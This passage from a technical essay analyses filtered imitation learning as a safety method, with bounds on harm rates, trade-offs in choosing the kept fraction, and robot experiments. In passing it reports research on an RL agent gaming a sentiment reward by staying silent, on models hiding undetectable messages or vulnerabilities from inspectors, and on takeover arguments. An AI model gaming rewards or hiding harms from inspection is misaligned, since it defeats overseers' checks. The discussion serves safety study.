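Let B be a harmful event, m its probability under the human distribution and ε the divergence KL(μ_p‖π). Suppose first that the selected distribution never produces B. If the learned policy produces it with probability b, only 1 − b remains for everything the selected operators do, so the divergence is at least −log(1 − b). Hence

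π(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε).

For small ε, the maximum probability of B is roughly ε. An error of 0.05 nats allows a probability of 4.9 per cent, and an error of 5 nats allows 99.3 per cent. A policy can reach this maximum by imitating μ_p with probability exp(−ε) and causing B the rest of the time.

If the selected distribution sometimes produces B, selection caps its probability there at m/p. To see how much the learned policy can add, take the squared Hellinger distance H², the sum of (√μ_p(x) − √π(x))² over all behaviours. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

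KL(μ_p‖π) = −2 × average of log √(π(x)/μ_p(x)) ≥ 2 − 2 × average of √(π(x)/μ_p(x)) = H²,

where the averages are over x drawn from μ_p. Sorting all behaviours into just two groups, B and everything else, cannot increase H². The difference between √π(B) and √μ_p(B) is therefore at most √ε, which gives

π(B) ≤ (√(m/p) + √ε)².

In the regular case from the previous section, the expected error is d/(2pN) nats. Substituting this for ε gives

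π(B) ≤ (1/p) × (√m + √(d/(2N)))².

Because d/(2pN) is an average over training runs, this last limit applies only to the average of π(B) over runs, and π(B) in a single run can exceed it.

### Which part is larger

The factor 1/p multiplies the whole expression. Selection on its own allows a probability of m/p, and estimation error on its own allows d/(2pN). The error is the larger of the two when

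Nm < d/2.

The product Nm is the expected number of demonstrations in the unfiltered pool that show the harm. Estimation error therefore dominates whenever this number is less than half the number of parameters. The kept fraction drops out of the comparison because a filter ten times stricter makes the harm up to ten times more common in the selected distribution but also leaves a tenth of the data.

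If people cause a harm once in a million episodes, a pool of a million demonstrations contains about one example of it. For a model with d = 100 parameters, that is far below d/2 = 50.

| Kept fraction p | Kept number n | Allowed by selection, m/p | Allowed by error, d/(2pN) | Combined limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00005 | 0.000065 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0005 | 0.00065 |
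| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0065 |

In every row, the limit from estimation error is 50 times the limit from selection. The combined limit is higher than their sum because squaring the bracket produces a cross term. It is also slightly loose. At p = 0.01, an error of 0.005 nats permits a probability of at most 0.0055, but the combined limit is 0.0065.

A larger pool lowers the combined limit, but slowly. With 50 million demonstrations, the two parts are equal and the combined limit is still four times m/p, the limit from selection alone. Bringing it within 10 per cent of m/p would take about 21 billion demonstrations, including about 21,000 examples of the harm.

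In the T-shirt example, the pool contains about ten torn shirts, so with 100 parameters, estimation error is again the larger term. At p = 0.1, the limit on the tear rate is 1 per cent from selection alone and 5 per cent from estimation error alone, but 10.5 per cent when the two are combined. The selected distribution stays within the tolerable 2 per cent down to p = 0.05, but the limit for the learned policy exceeds 2 per cent once p falls below about 0.52. The laboratory could therefore discard only about half its recordings before losing the assurance that the policy's tear rate is tolerable.

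The same derivation works for costs. If an episode costs between 0 and C, and people's average cost is E, the expected cost of the learned policy is at most

(1/p) × (√E + √(Cd/(2N)))².

Suppose a torn shirt costs $20 and the worst possible accident, the robot wrecking itself, costs $50,000. People never cause that accident, and their average cost is 2 cents per shirt. At p = 0.1, selection alone would limit the average cost to 20 cents per shirt, but the limit for the learned policy is about $2,500, nearly all of it due to an accident that never appears in the data.

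### When error falls more slowly

The kept fraction cancels only because the regular error is proportional to 1/n. Suppose instead that the error is A/√n for some constant A. Keeping a tenth of the pool still multiplies the part from selection by 10, but multiplies the part from error by only 3.2. Stricter filtering then increases the part from selection relative to the part from error.

How much this matters depends on A. If A = 0.05, the error for the full pool of a million is the same 0.00005 nats as before. At p = 0.01 it is 0.0005 nats, five times what selection allows, and the two are equal at p = 0.0004, where 400 demonstrations remain. But a model that learns slowly will often start with a larger error. If A = 5, which makes the slow and regular rates give the same error at 100 demonstrations, the error at p = 0.01 is 0.05 nats, or 500 times what selection allows. A larger pool also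 helps less, since cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many demonstrations.

If the model is misspecified and 0.01 nats of error remain however much data the laboratory collects, the upper limit on the probability of any harm stays at about 1 per cent or higher. More demonstrations then cannot restore the guarantee that selection gives for rare harms.

### Harmless slips

These limits all describe the worst case, in which all the estimation error goes into the harmful event. When 10,000 demonstrations remain, each of the 100 parameters contributes 0.00005 nats of error on average. To match the 0.0001 nats that selection allows, the errors in two parameters would have to go entirely into the harmful event. Most of the error may instead be harmless, such as folding the left sleeve first slightly too often.

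The limit is much lower if the model can produce only what the selected operators do and merely gets the frequencies a little wrong. For small errors of this type, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit of about

(m/p) × (1 + √(d/(Nm))).

In the example this is 0.0011 at p = 0.01, a sixth of the general limit, and an event the selected operators never cause stays at zero. Much therefore depends on whether the model puts probability on behaviour outside the data. A machine that replayed one of the kept recordings at random would meet the original guarantee on average, even with ten recordings. But it would be useless for a shirt that landed differently, and a model that can handle new shirts has to do things nobody recorded.

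This weakness exists without filtering, too. The table's first row describes a clone of the entire pool, and its limit is already 65 times the human rate. Filtering at p = 0.01 raises that limit by a factor of 100, as it does for a perfect copy. A filtered clone's errors are likely to be larger, but a designer who would deploy a clone of all the demonstrations, and who considers its errors harmless, has little reason to consider the filtered clone's errors a different kind of danger.

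Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that imitators are unlikely to cause the worst harms. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so and then let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any person. Training an advanced imitator makes it harder to distinguish from people, and therefore less likely to behave this way. The argument is persuasive for routine behaviour, but less so for an act that occurs once in ten thousand episodes, which barely affects the training loss, or for situations no demonstrator has faced, where there are no recordings to match.

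A forum post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives a reason why a model's errors might be worse than slips. Human decisions come from planning, so a model that imitates them well has probably learned something close to planning. Its mistakes could then be competent plans with the wrong aim. This worry seems remote for a small network that folds shirts and more serious for a large model trained on a wide range of human decisions. The size of the divergence doesn't show which kind of error a model makes, because a nat of clumsiness counts the same as a nat of misdirected planning.

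### Testing for rare harms

A laboratory can also run the learned policy and count accidents. If the true accident rate per trial is r, the probability of no accidents in k independent trials is (1 − r)^k. This probability falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/k, so k trials without an accident show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/k.

For p = 0.01 in the table above, 600 clean trials would rule out a rate above 0.005. Confirming the rate of 0.0001 that selection alone would allow takes 30,000 clean trials, and confirming the human rate of one in a million takes 3 million. If each fold lasts a minute and the robot runs nonstop, these tests last ten hours, three weeks and almost six years, respectively.

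Running thirty thousand unattended trials takes much less effort than collecting a million human recordings, so for moderately rare harms, testing may be the better use of a laboratory's time. But a policy needs to be much safer than the limit of 3/k to have a good chance of passing. A policy whose true accident rate is half that limit gets through k trials without an accident only 22 per cent of the time, while one at a tenth of the limit does so 74 per cent of the time. Changing p and retraining produces a new policy, which has to go through all k trials again.

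The trials also have to resemble the robot's real work. If one shirt in a hundred arrives inside out, 30,000 trials include about 300 such shirts, which is only enough to show that the harm rate for inside-out shirts is below 1 per cent.

A trial counts as clean only if someone would have noticed the harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes how a model can hide a message in an image, or a vulnerability in a long program, so that inspecting the output provably cannot detect it. Apparently clean trials cannot put a limit on the rate of such harms, however many are run.

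### Whether the human distribution matters more

The commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* who suggested training a student model on filtered data expects the purely statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to be fairly unimportant. The commenter thinks the greater danger is that the training distribution was never safe.

The derivation above supports this for common harms. Suppose people cause a harm in 1 per cent of episodes. A pool of a million demonstrations then contains 10,000 examples of the harm, and estimation error raises the limit to only about 15 per cent above m/p. At p = 0.1, selection alone allows a harm rate of 10 per cent, so the laboratory would do better to retrain its operators or remove the harmful recordings than to record more demonstrations of the same kind.

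The balance reverses for rare harms. The same reader thinks quantilizers are worth using when the training distribution really is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. A safe distribution has a small m, which is what brings Nm below d/2. So where quantilizers look most attractive, most of the risk that the designer cannot rule out comes from the model's errors rather than from the people it imitates.

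### Optimising against a learned imitator

Selecting among a trained model's outputs increases the danger because it searches the model's errors for high scores, although the same limit of (1/p) × (√m + √(d/(2N)))² applies to it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that stricter selection from a generative model is more likely to return something that isn't human-like at all. Filtering before training avoids this search because it scores only things that people did.

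Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study a stronger search: reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a base model that imitates human text. Developers commonly train language models this way. The penalty uses the safe direction of the divergence, KL(agent‖base model), but the base model only approximates people.

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and maximises reward from then on. The demonstrations contain no evidence to tell the two apart, because the event has not yet occurred. If describing the event and the new behaviour makes the twin's program Δ bits longer, the imitator gives the twin at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. An agent that waits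 for the event and then maximises reward therefore diverges from the imitator by roughly Δ bits in total, however long it continues.

More demonstrations hardly help. Simple events that appear in them are no longer new, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive an automatic classifier rated the student's replies. Over a whole conversation of 256 tokens, the word fragments in which such models write, the agent was allowed to diverge from the base model by 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.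 Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. After those, the base model itself predicted more silence, so staying silent added little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time.

Selection at p = 1/22,000 has a divergence budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, as the agent did. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved more than 10 nats away from human behaviour. In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the base model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time and the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time.

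The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent exploiting a simple pattern to which the imitator still gave some probability. It does not show that high-reward strategies are easy for the agent to adopt because they are simple to describe, since silence would have been simple whether or not it earned a reward. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build.

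For filtered imitation, the result is mainly a warning about further training of the clone. A clone of the kept demonstrations may also give some probability to strange behaviour in new situations, but sampling from the clone does not increase that probability. If a laboratory then improves the clone by reinforcement learning and relies on a divergence penalty for safety, the new training creates pressure to find the strange behaviour and make it common.

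On LessWrong, readers of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* compared the experiment to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that cause a classifier to fail. One suggested penalising divergence at several scales, so that both the individual words and a summary of the conversation would have to look normal. That might catch a silent teacher, though the reader acknowledged that it would need testing. Another objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until people want a system to do something they could not do themselves.

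### Learners that restore a cap

An imitator can avoid the problem by never giving an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose one that keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

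If the true model is in the set of plausible models, the imitator chooses each action for itself with at most that action's true probability. If the demonstrations come from the selected distribution, this is at most 1/p times the human probability, so the selection guarantee again holds for everything the imitator does on its own. Keeping fewer demonstrations leaves more models plausible, and they disagree more, which leads to more requests for help instead of more risk. The person who answers those requests has to be as good as the operators whose demonstrations survived the filter.

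The imitator asks for help less often over time. In a toy problem with about half a million candidate models, it recommended restaurants to a travel agency's demanding clients and asked for help about 490 times in 32,768 steps. No client left the agency in any of 20 runs.

The formal results are much weaker than the toy problem suggests. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, but their bound is too loose to be practical. With two available actions, a single step, a prior weight of one half on the true model, and a threshold that admits each model with at least 1 per cent of the combined weight of itself and all higher-ranked models, the bound falls below one only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability under 10^(−200). The method also requires the true demonstrator to be among the candidates,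 and nobody has found a practical way to run it with large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of networks might approximate the set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out an important alternative.

Consensus sampling, which Kalai and colleagues propose, is a practical way to use an ensemble today. It needs k models that can each generate outputs and compute the probability of any given output. The designer chooses how many models, s, to treat as safe, but doesn't need to know which ones they are. The procedure picks a model at random, draws a candidate output from it, and computes the candidate's probability under each of the k models. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted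 nothing after R attempts, it abstains.

For every possible set of harmful outputs, the risk from consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If three clones cause a harm with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.005, picking one at random gives a risk of about 0.0017. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling keeps the risk at or below 0.0005, because the first two clones give little probability to the third one's mistakes.

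This cap is relative to the safest models, not to people. Clones trained on the same kept demonstrations share gaps, and if all three mishandle inside-out shirts in the same way, the procedure will accept the mistake. Training each clone on its own third of the kept set makes their errors more independent but triples the regular error of each.

The models' distributions also have to overlap enough for the procedure to produce an output. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each output. The procedure then abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. With R = 5, that is 3 per cent for Z = 0.5 and 95 per cent for Z = 0.01. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. The overlap could be smaller still for whole episodes of robot movement, where small differences accumulate over hundreds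 of steps.

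## The fraction that gives the best performance

For average performance, the benefit of filtering is the selection gain, the rise in the average score of the demonstrations that the model imitates. Estimation error takes away some of that gain. The robot's net improvement over the average person is

selection gain − loss from estimation error.

Rare harms hardly affect an average, so the fraction that performs best may be smaller than the safety limits allow.

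### Quantile filtering

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses this trade-off for QFIL, a method that filters single actions instead of whole episodes. QFIL uses each action's Q-value, which is the expected total reward from taking that action and then continuing as the demonstrators do.

For each recorded situation, QFIL estimates the Q-values of the actions the demonstrators might have taken, which gives a distribution of values for that situation. It discards the recorded action if its estimated value falls below the τ-quantile of this distribution, where τ is chosen by the designer. It then runs ordinary imitation learning on the remaining data. With τ = 0.9, QFIL keeps an action only if it ranks in the top tenth for its situation, so the kept fraction is p = 1 − τ.

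Because the cut-off depends on the situation, demonstrations with fitted sheets aren't ranked against demonstrations with socks. The drawback is that selecting at every decision adds divergence, up to a total of 230 nats over 100 decisions at p = 0.1.

### The error terms

The paper's Proposition 1 states that the filtered policy improves on the demonstrators', apart from error terms. A simplified version for a task with a single decision shows what these terms do. Let Q-values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the filter keeps the same fraction p in every situation. Then

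improvement over people ≥ G − η/p − D.

- G is the rise in average estimated value that perfect imitation of the kept actions would bring. It is never negative, because the filter keeps the actions with the highest estimates.
- η is the average absolute error of the estimated Q-values over human actions. Selection can make a wrongly valued action up to 1/p times as common, so this error can grow by the same factor.
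- D is the average total variation distance between the learned policy and the filtered one, over the situations that the robot faces.

G increases as p falls, but so do the two errors. If D is proportional to 1/√n, keeping a fraction p of the data multiplies it by p^(−1/2). Proposition 1 is more pessimistic because it also divides the imitation error by p. That term then grows as p^(−3/2), so keeping a tenth of the data multiplies it by 32 instead of 3.2.

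The extra 1/p comes from the proof in Appendix C. Training reduces errors in the situations found in the kept data, but performance depends on the situations that arise when the trained model is used. Let P(E) be the overall probability that a recorded action passes the filter, and P(E|s) the probability in situation s. By Bayes' rule, s is P(E)/P(E|s) times as common in the whole dataset as in the kept data. The proof replaces P(E) with its largest possible value, 1, which leaves 1/P(E|s), or 1/p.

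This step makes the bound looser than necessary. Under the proposition's third assumption, the filter keeps the same share in every situation, so P(E) and P(E|s) both equal p and their ratio is 1. Without the extra factor, this part of the error grows only as p^(−1/2).

A laboratory needs a correction when it ranks whole demonstrations against one global cut-off. In the earlier example, half the shirts are large, but only 1 per cent of the large-shirt demonstrations are among the fastest tenth of the pool. Large shirts therefore make up 5 per cent of the kept data but 50 per cent of the robot's work, so errors on them count ten times as much at work as in training. Even here, the proof's method would overstate the factor, giving 1/0.01 = 100 instead of the exact 0.1/0.01 = 10.

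*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* handles this more precisely in its appendix. The error from finite data in its theorem for top-% behaviour cloning has a factor C for the mismatch between the situations the ideal policy meets and those in the kept data, but no separate 1/p. The lowest probability of clearing the cut-off, α, affects only the term for random outcomes. (The appendix prints the sample size as (1 − ρ)N, where ρ is the kept fraction, but the main text correctly has ρN.)

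*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* also includes a synthetic experiment, repeated with 50 random seeds, in which the best quantile depended on dataset size. A value of p that worked well in one project may therefore be a poor choice for another with more or less data.

### A simple model

The following model is an illustration, not a fit to any experiment. Suppose that scores follow a standard normal distribution, so the average person scores 0 and the unit is one standard deviation. Let z be the cut-off that a fraction p of people exceed, and φ the normal density. The kept demonstrations have an average score of φ(z)/p, which is the selection gain. Suppose also that estimation error costs 10/√(pN). For a pool of N = 1,000, the model gives these values:

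| Kept fraction p | Kept number n | Selection gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1.76 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.06 | 1.41 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 2.67 | 3.16 | −0.50 |

A model trained to imitate the whole pool does slightly worse than the average person, because it copies average behaviour imperfectly. Stricter filtering improves performance until about 110 demonstrations remain. Keeping only ten gives worse performance than not filtering.

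The best cut-off follows from a short argument. Removing the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of the kept demonstrations, which score about z, raises the average by 1 per cent of the difference between the gain and z. It also raises the loss by half a per cent, since the loss is proportional to 1/√n. The two effects balance when

selection gain − z = loss/2.

The net value changes slowly near the optimum. Moving from p = 0.1 to p = 0.25 lowers it by only 0.12 standard deviations and reduces the divergence budget from 2.3 to 1.4 nats. A designer who is unsure can keep a larger fraction of demonstrations than the optimum, which gives a stronger safety guarantee and lowers the net value only slightly.

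*Filter, Then Reweight* (2026) found a similar rise and fall when it trained language models to imitate a stronger teacher model and discarded the attempts to which the teacher assigned the lowest probability. Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks was 58.5 per cent with a tenth of the attempts discarded, 60.8 per cent with a fifth, 58.8 per cent with three tenths and 58.1 per cent with four tenths.

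### Larger pools

Solving the balance equation for other pool sizes shows how the best fraction changes:

| Pool size N | Best kept number n | Best p | Divergence budget, nats | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.8 | −0.61 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 0.11 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 190 | 0.019 | 4.0 | 1.71 |
| 100,000 | 275 | 0.0028 | 5.9 | 2.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 370 | 0.00037 | 7.9 | 3.11 |

When the pool grows a hundredfold, from 1,000 demonstrations to 100,000, the best number to keep grows only from about 110 to 275. The best p therefore falls by a factor of about 40, almost as fast as 1/N. A laboratory that cares only about average performance would use nearly all of its additional data to select more strictly.

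The best number of demonstrations to keep depends mainly on how hard the task is to learn. If the loss were 5/√n instead of 10/√n, the best number to keep from a pool of 1,000 would fall from about 110 to 39.

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) derive the exact error of a linear classifier trained on a chosen fraction of labelled examples, and compare keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random subset of the same size. Keeping a small fraction gives the lowest error only when data are abundant and the labels are accurate. When data are scarce or the labels are inaccurate, keeping every example is best. Their filter selects for difficulty instead of quality, so the result supports the claim that the best fraction depends on pool size but is little help in choosing p for demonstrations.

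### Which limit applies first

In small pools, scarce data limit p before safety does. In large pools, the divergence budget becomes the tighter limit.

The T-shirt laboratory can tolerate a divergence of up to 3.0 nats, so p can be as low as 0.05. With 1,000 demonstrations, the simple model's best fraction is 0.11, and the laboratory has no reason to approach its safety limit because stricter filtering would make the robot worse. With 10,000 demonstrations, the best fraction is 0.019, which is below the 0.05 limit. The best fraction is 0.05 at about 2,900 demonstrations, so the safety limit affects the choice only above that number.

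The limit reduces the net value more as the pool grows. Keeping p at 0.05 lowers it from 1.71 to 1.62 with 10,000 demonstrations, from 2.47 to 1.92 with 100,000, and from 3.11 to 2.02 with a million. The net value at p = 0.05 cannot exceed the selection gain of 2.06, however much data the laboratory collects. Beyond 2,900 demonstrations, new recordings can still reduce estimation error, but the limit prevents the laboratory from using them to select more strictly.

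These figures use the divergence budget of exact selection. The previous section's limit on tear rates also allows for errors in the learned policy, and with 10,000 demonstrations it requires p to be at least about 0.52. The net value at that p is only 0.63, so requiring assurance for the learned policy lowers the net value by about 1.1 standard deviations. Safety then becomes the tighter limit in a much smaller pool.

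### Other kinds of score

The model assumes that a stricter cut-off always finds better demonstrations, which isn't true when the score records only success or failure. If a fraction q of demonstrations succeed, the selection gain is

min(1, q/p) − q.

Once p falls to q, every kept demonstration is a success and the gain reaches its maximum of 1 − q. Any further cut discards successes at random, which increases the loss from having less data without increasing the gain. If 90 per cent of demonstrations succeed, the gain cannot exceed 0.1, and a modest loss can cancel it.

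*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compares cloning the best episodes with cloning all of them. On three real robot tasks, reaching, sliding and lifting, about 90 per cent of the recorded episodes completed the task with good scores. Cloning the top 90 per cent gave average scores of 0.90, 0.66 and 0.78, while cloning everything gave 0.92, 0.68 and 0.82. On a harder pick-and-place task, where half the episodes succeeded, the top half gave 0.72 and the full dataset 0.82. Each difference is smaller than the reported spread of the scores, so none is convincing alone, but all four favour the full dataset.

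Scores with a heavier upper tail have the opposite effect, because the best demonstrations are then much better than the good ones. If scores follow an exponential distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the selection gain is log(1/p), which equals the divergence budget. With the same loss of 10/√n, the best number of demonstrations to keep is 25 regardless of pool size, so for N = 1,000 the best p is 0.025 instead of 0.11.

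With still heavier tails, the formula can predict the best performance from imitating a single demonstration. That result mostly shows that 10/√n does not describe the loss when n is close to one. Very high scores are also suspect, since they may come from luck or a fault in the scoring.

The best p is larger when the score is unreliable. If the score and the true quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, selecting by score gives only half the gain in quality that a perfect score would, while the loss from keeping fewer demonstrations is unchanged. For a pool of 1,000, the best number to keep rises from about 110 to 270, and the net value at 270 is close to zero. Improving the score may then be worth more than recording more demonstrations.

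### Tasks and demonstrators

The loss of 10/√n is also an assumption. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots on different numbers of demonstrations and found that the failure rate fell roughly as n^(−b), where b depended on the task and how much precision it required. The exponent was 0.72 for inserting a peg with 10 millimetres of clearance, 0.19 for inserting one with 4 millimetres, and 0.06 for stacking slender blocks on the smallest base. If these curves held for filtered data, keeping a random tenth would multiply the failure rate by 5.2 in the first case, 1.5 in the second and 1.15 in the third. An exponent of 0.06 means that neither losing nor adding data changes the failure rate much, not that the robot learns quickly.

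The model also treats every demonstration as equally useful for learning. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same nut and can tasks that Belkhale and colleagues used. They trained policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations from two experienced operators, two inexperienced ones, or a mixture. On the nut task, with a limit of 25 seconds, a dataset from the inexperienced operators had to be 1.55 times as large to reach the same success rate.

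A half-and-half dataset had to be about 1.38 times as large as one from experienced operators. That is 13 per cent more than the 1.22 times it would have needed if each demonstration kept that value in a mixture. Mixing operators therefore increased the number of demonstrations needed. With 100 demonstrations and a longer limit of 100 seconds, policies trained on the mixture succeeded in 47 per cent of episodes, compared with 52 per cent for those trained only on inexperienced operators.

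Even so, for mixed pools of 24 to 80 demonstrations, keeping everything worked better than keeping only the better half. Guo and colleagues tried four pool sizes in this range, each split equally between experienced and inexperienced operators, and including the inexperienced operators' demonstrations raised success at every size. They estimate that adding 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 40 from experienced ones helped as much as adding 18 more from experienced operators.

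The best fraction can differ greatly between tasks that look similar. *CUPID* (2025) reports that on the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made policies worse, while on a simple lifting task, about 15 per cent of the dataset was enough for the best performance. A policy trained on all the lifting data succeeded every time, so most of the demonstrations were redundant.

### Estimating the loss from random subsets

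A laboratory can measure its own loss curve by training on random subsets of the pool. A random subset has the same average quality as the pool, so any fall in performance comes from having fewer demonstrations.

*FOMI* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on 100 demonstrations per task, on a random 50 of these, and on a random 25 of the 50. Average success was 78.4, 59.1 and 42.0 per cent, respectively. Filtering at p = 0.5 would therefore outperform training on all 100 only if the best 50 demonstrations beat a random 50 by more than 19.3 percentage points. At p = 0.25, the best 25 would have to beat a random 25 by more than 36.4 points.

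This suggests a procedure for choosing p:

1. Draw nested random subsets of the pool, for example 100, 50, 25 and 12 per cent, and train several models with different random seeds on each.
2. Run every model on the same set of test situations and record its success rate.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the results. Guo and colleagues fit the logarithm of the odds of success as a straight line in log n, and Xu and colleagues do the same with the logarithm of the failure rate.
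4. For each p under consideration, train on the best pN demonstrations and compare the result with the curve at n = pN. The difference is the gain from selection, and the fall of the curve from N to pN is the loss.

Using measured success also puts the gain and the loss in the same units, whereas a gain in folding speed can't be subtracted directly from a loss in success rate.

Fitting a curve to small subsets is also a common way to forecast how much more data a project needs, which is the subject of *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022). Choosing p is easier than forecasting, because a filtered dataset is always smaller than the pool, so the designer only has to read the curve between measured points. The curve's shape still needs checking, because no single form fits all learning curves, though many follow a power law or an exponential (Viering and Loog, *The Shape of Learning Curves*,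 2021). *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) found that about 14 per cent of the curves in a large database were significantly ill-behaved, for example because performance got worse with more data.

The curve is specific to one training method as well as one task. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained several policies to put a green ball in a basket with a real robot arm. ACT, a policy trained from scratch, succeeded in 1 of 40 episodes with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. A fine-tuned pretrained model succeeded in 16 of 40 with 12 demonstrations and 28 of 40 with 25, then stayed near 70 per cent up to 200. Judging by these curves, keeping only one eighth of the 200 demonstrations, or 25, would slightly reduce the pretrained model's success rate but greatly reduce ACT's.

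However, the pretrained model's plateau may partly be an artefact. Cowling used the same number of training steps for every dataset size, so the models with 200 demonstrations were trained on each frame about 17 times less often than those with 12, and may have needed longer training. If so, the flat curve understates how much strict filtering hurts performance by discarding demonstrations. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by training each policy until it converged.

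Tests with few episodes can also mislead. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice on ten episodes, the number of successes differed by two on average. Separating success rates of 59 and 78 per cent by two standard errors takes about 45 episodes per model. Prediction error cannot replace these tests, because Xu and colleagues also found that it did not reliably track success.

The time limit also matters. When Guo and colleagues allowed 100 seconds for the nut task instead of 25, the inexperienced operators' dataset had to be only 1.11 times as large as the experienced operators', instead of 1.55 times. Most of the apparent difference in quality came from the inexperienced operators' slowness, so a laboratory that doesn't mind a slow robot would gain much less from filtering them out.

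Finally, the best demonstrations may have a different loss curve from the full pool, because they may be more consistent or omit some situations. In Guo and colleagues' data, success rose more steeply with dataset size when the operators were all experienced than when the dataset included inexperienced ones. Training on random subsets of the kept demonstrations shows whether performance is still rising at n = pN. If it is, a larger pool filtered at the same p would improve the robot without using more of the divergence budget.

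## Experiments that filter demonstrations

Filtering has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. In pools of a few hundred sound demonstrations, discarding the weaker ones has gained little or nothing. When many of the demonstrations in a pool fail or use unreliable methods, removing them has raised success rates by tens of percentage points.

### Filtered human play as a quantilizer

Carey ran the most direct test of filtered imitation as a form of quantilization. People played three simple games, and the score used for ranking measured only part of what the designer wanted.

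| Game | Ranking score | True performance | Pool size N | Kept at p = 0.1 | Kept at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Reaching the goal quickly | 901 | 90 | 9 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Distance covered plus time upright | 3,835 | 384 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | 38 | 4 |

Reinforcement-learning agents trained to maximise the ranking scores got high scores without doing the tasks well. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, the one-legged robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The filtered clones beat these agents on true performance in all three games.

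The filtered clones compared less favorably with a clone trained on the whole pool. Filtering gave a clear gain only in Hopper at p = 0.01. Larger fractions made little difference in Hopper, and in the other two games the filtered clones did somewhat worse than the unfiltered clone.

Hopper had by far the largest pool, so a shortage of data could explain this pattern. But the 38 best Hopper episodes are also a small sample. Recording all 3,835 took about four hours, so 38 of average length last under two and a half minutes. That may still have been enough to train the clone, a very small network with two layers of 20 units.

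The ranking score is another possible explanation. Human players who leaned further forward in Hopper also tended to perform better, so ranking by lean selected good episodes. A car's position is less clearly related to how quickly it reaches the goal. Training clones on random subsets of the same size would have distinguished a bad ranking from a lack of data, but Carey did not do this.

Video Pinball adds a little evidence. Even the points that clones scored showed no clear trend as p fell, although the ranking selected for points. This could reflect too little data, or luck if the highest-scoring games were partly lucky, but not a mismatch between the ranking score and true performance.

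Carey notes that the selection guarantee leaves out estimation error and the uncertainty in the cut-off that comes from having only a sample of human behaviour. By the formula given earlier, the share of human play above the cut-off has a relative standard deviation of about 16 per cent with 38 episodes and 51 per cent with four.

Filtering worked best in Hopper, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee does apply in Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the reward is never positive. These results are consistent with the guarantee because it limits the worst case, while the experiment measured averages.

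The paper's description of its method gives a range of fractions from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The five training runs averaged for each result show how much training varies, but not how much the result depends on which few episodes were kept.

### Separating size from selection

*CuraEval* compares training on each filtered set with training on a random subset of the same size, which Carey's experiment does not do. This comparison separates the harm of having fewer demonstrations from the benefit of selecting them.

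The main experiments use the simulated nut and can tasks described earlier. Each task has 300 successful demonstrations by six operators at three levels of skill. The main model is Diffusion Policy, which generates a movement by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Every model trained for the same number of steps, whatever the size of its dataset.

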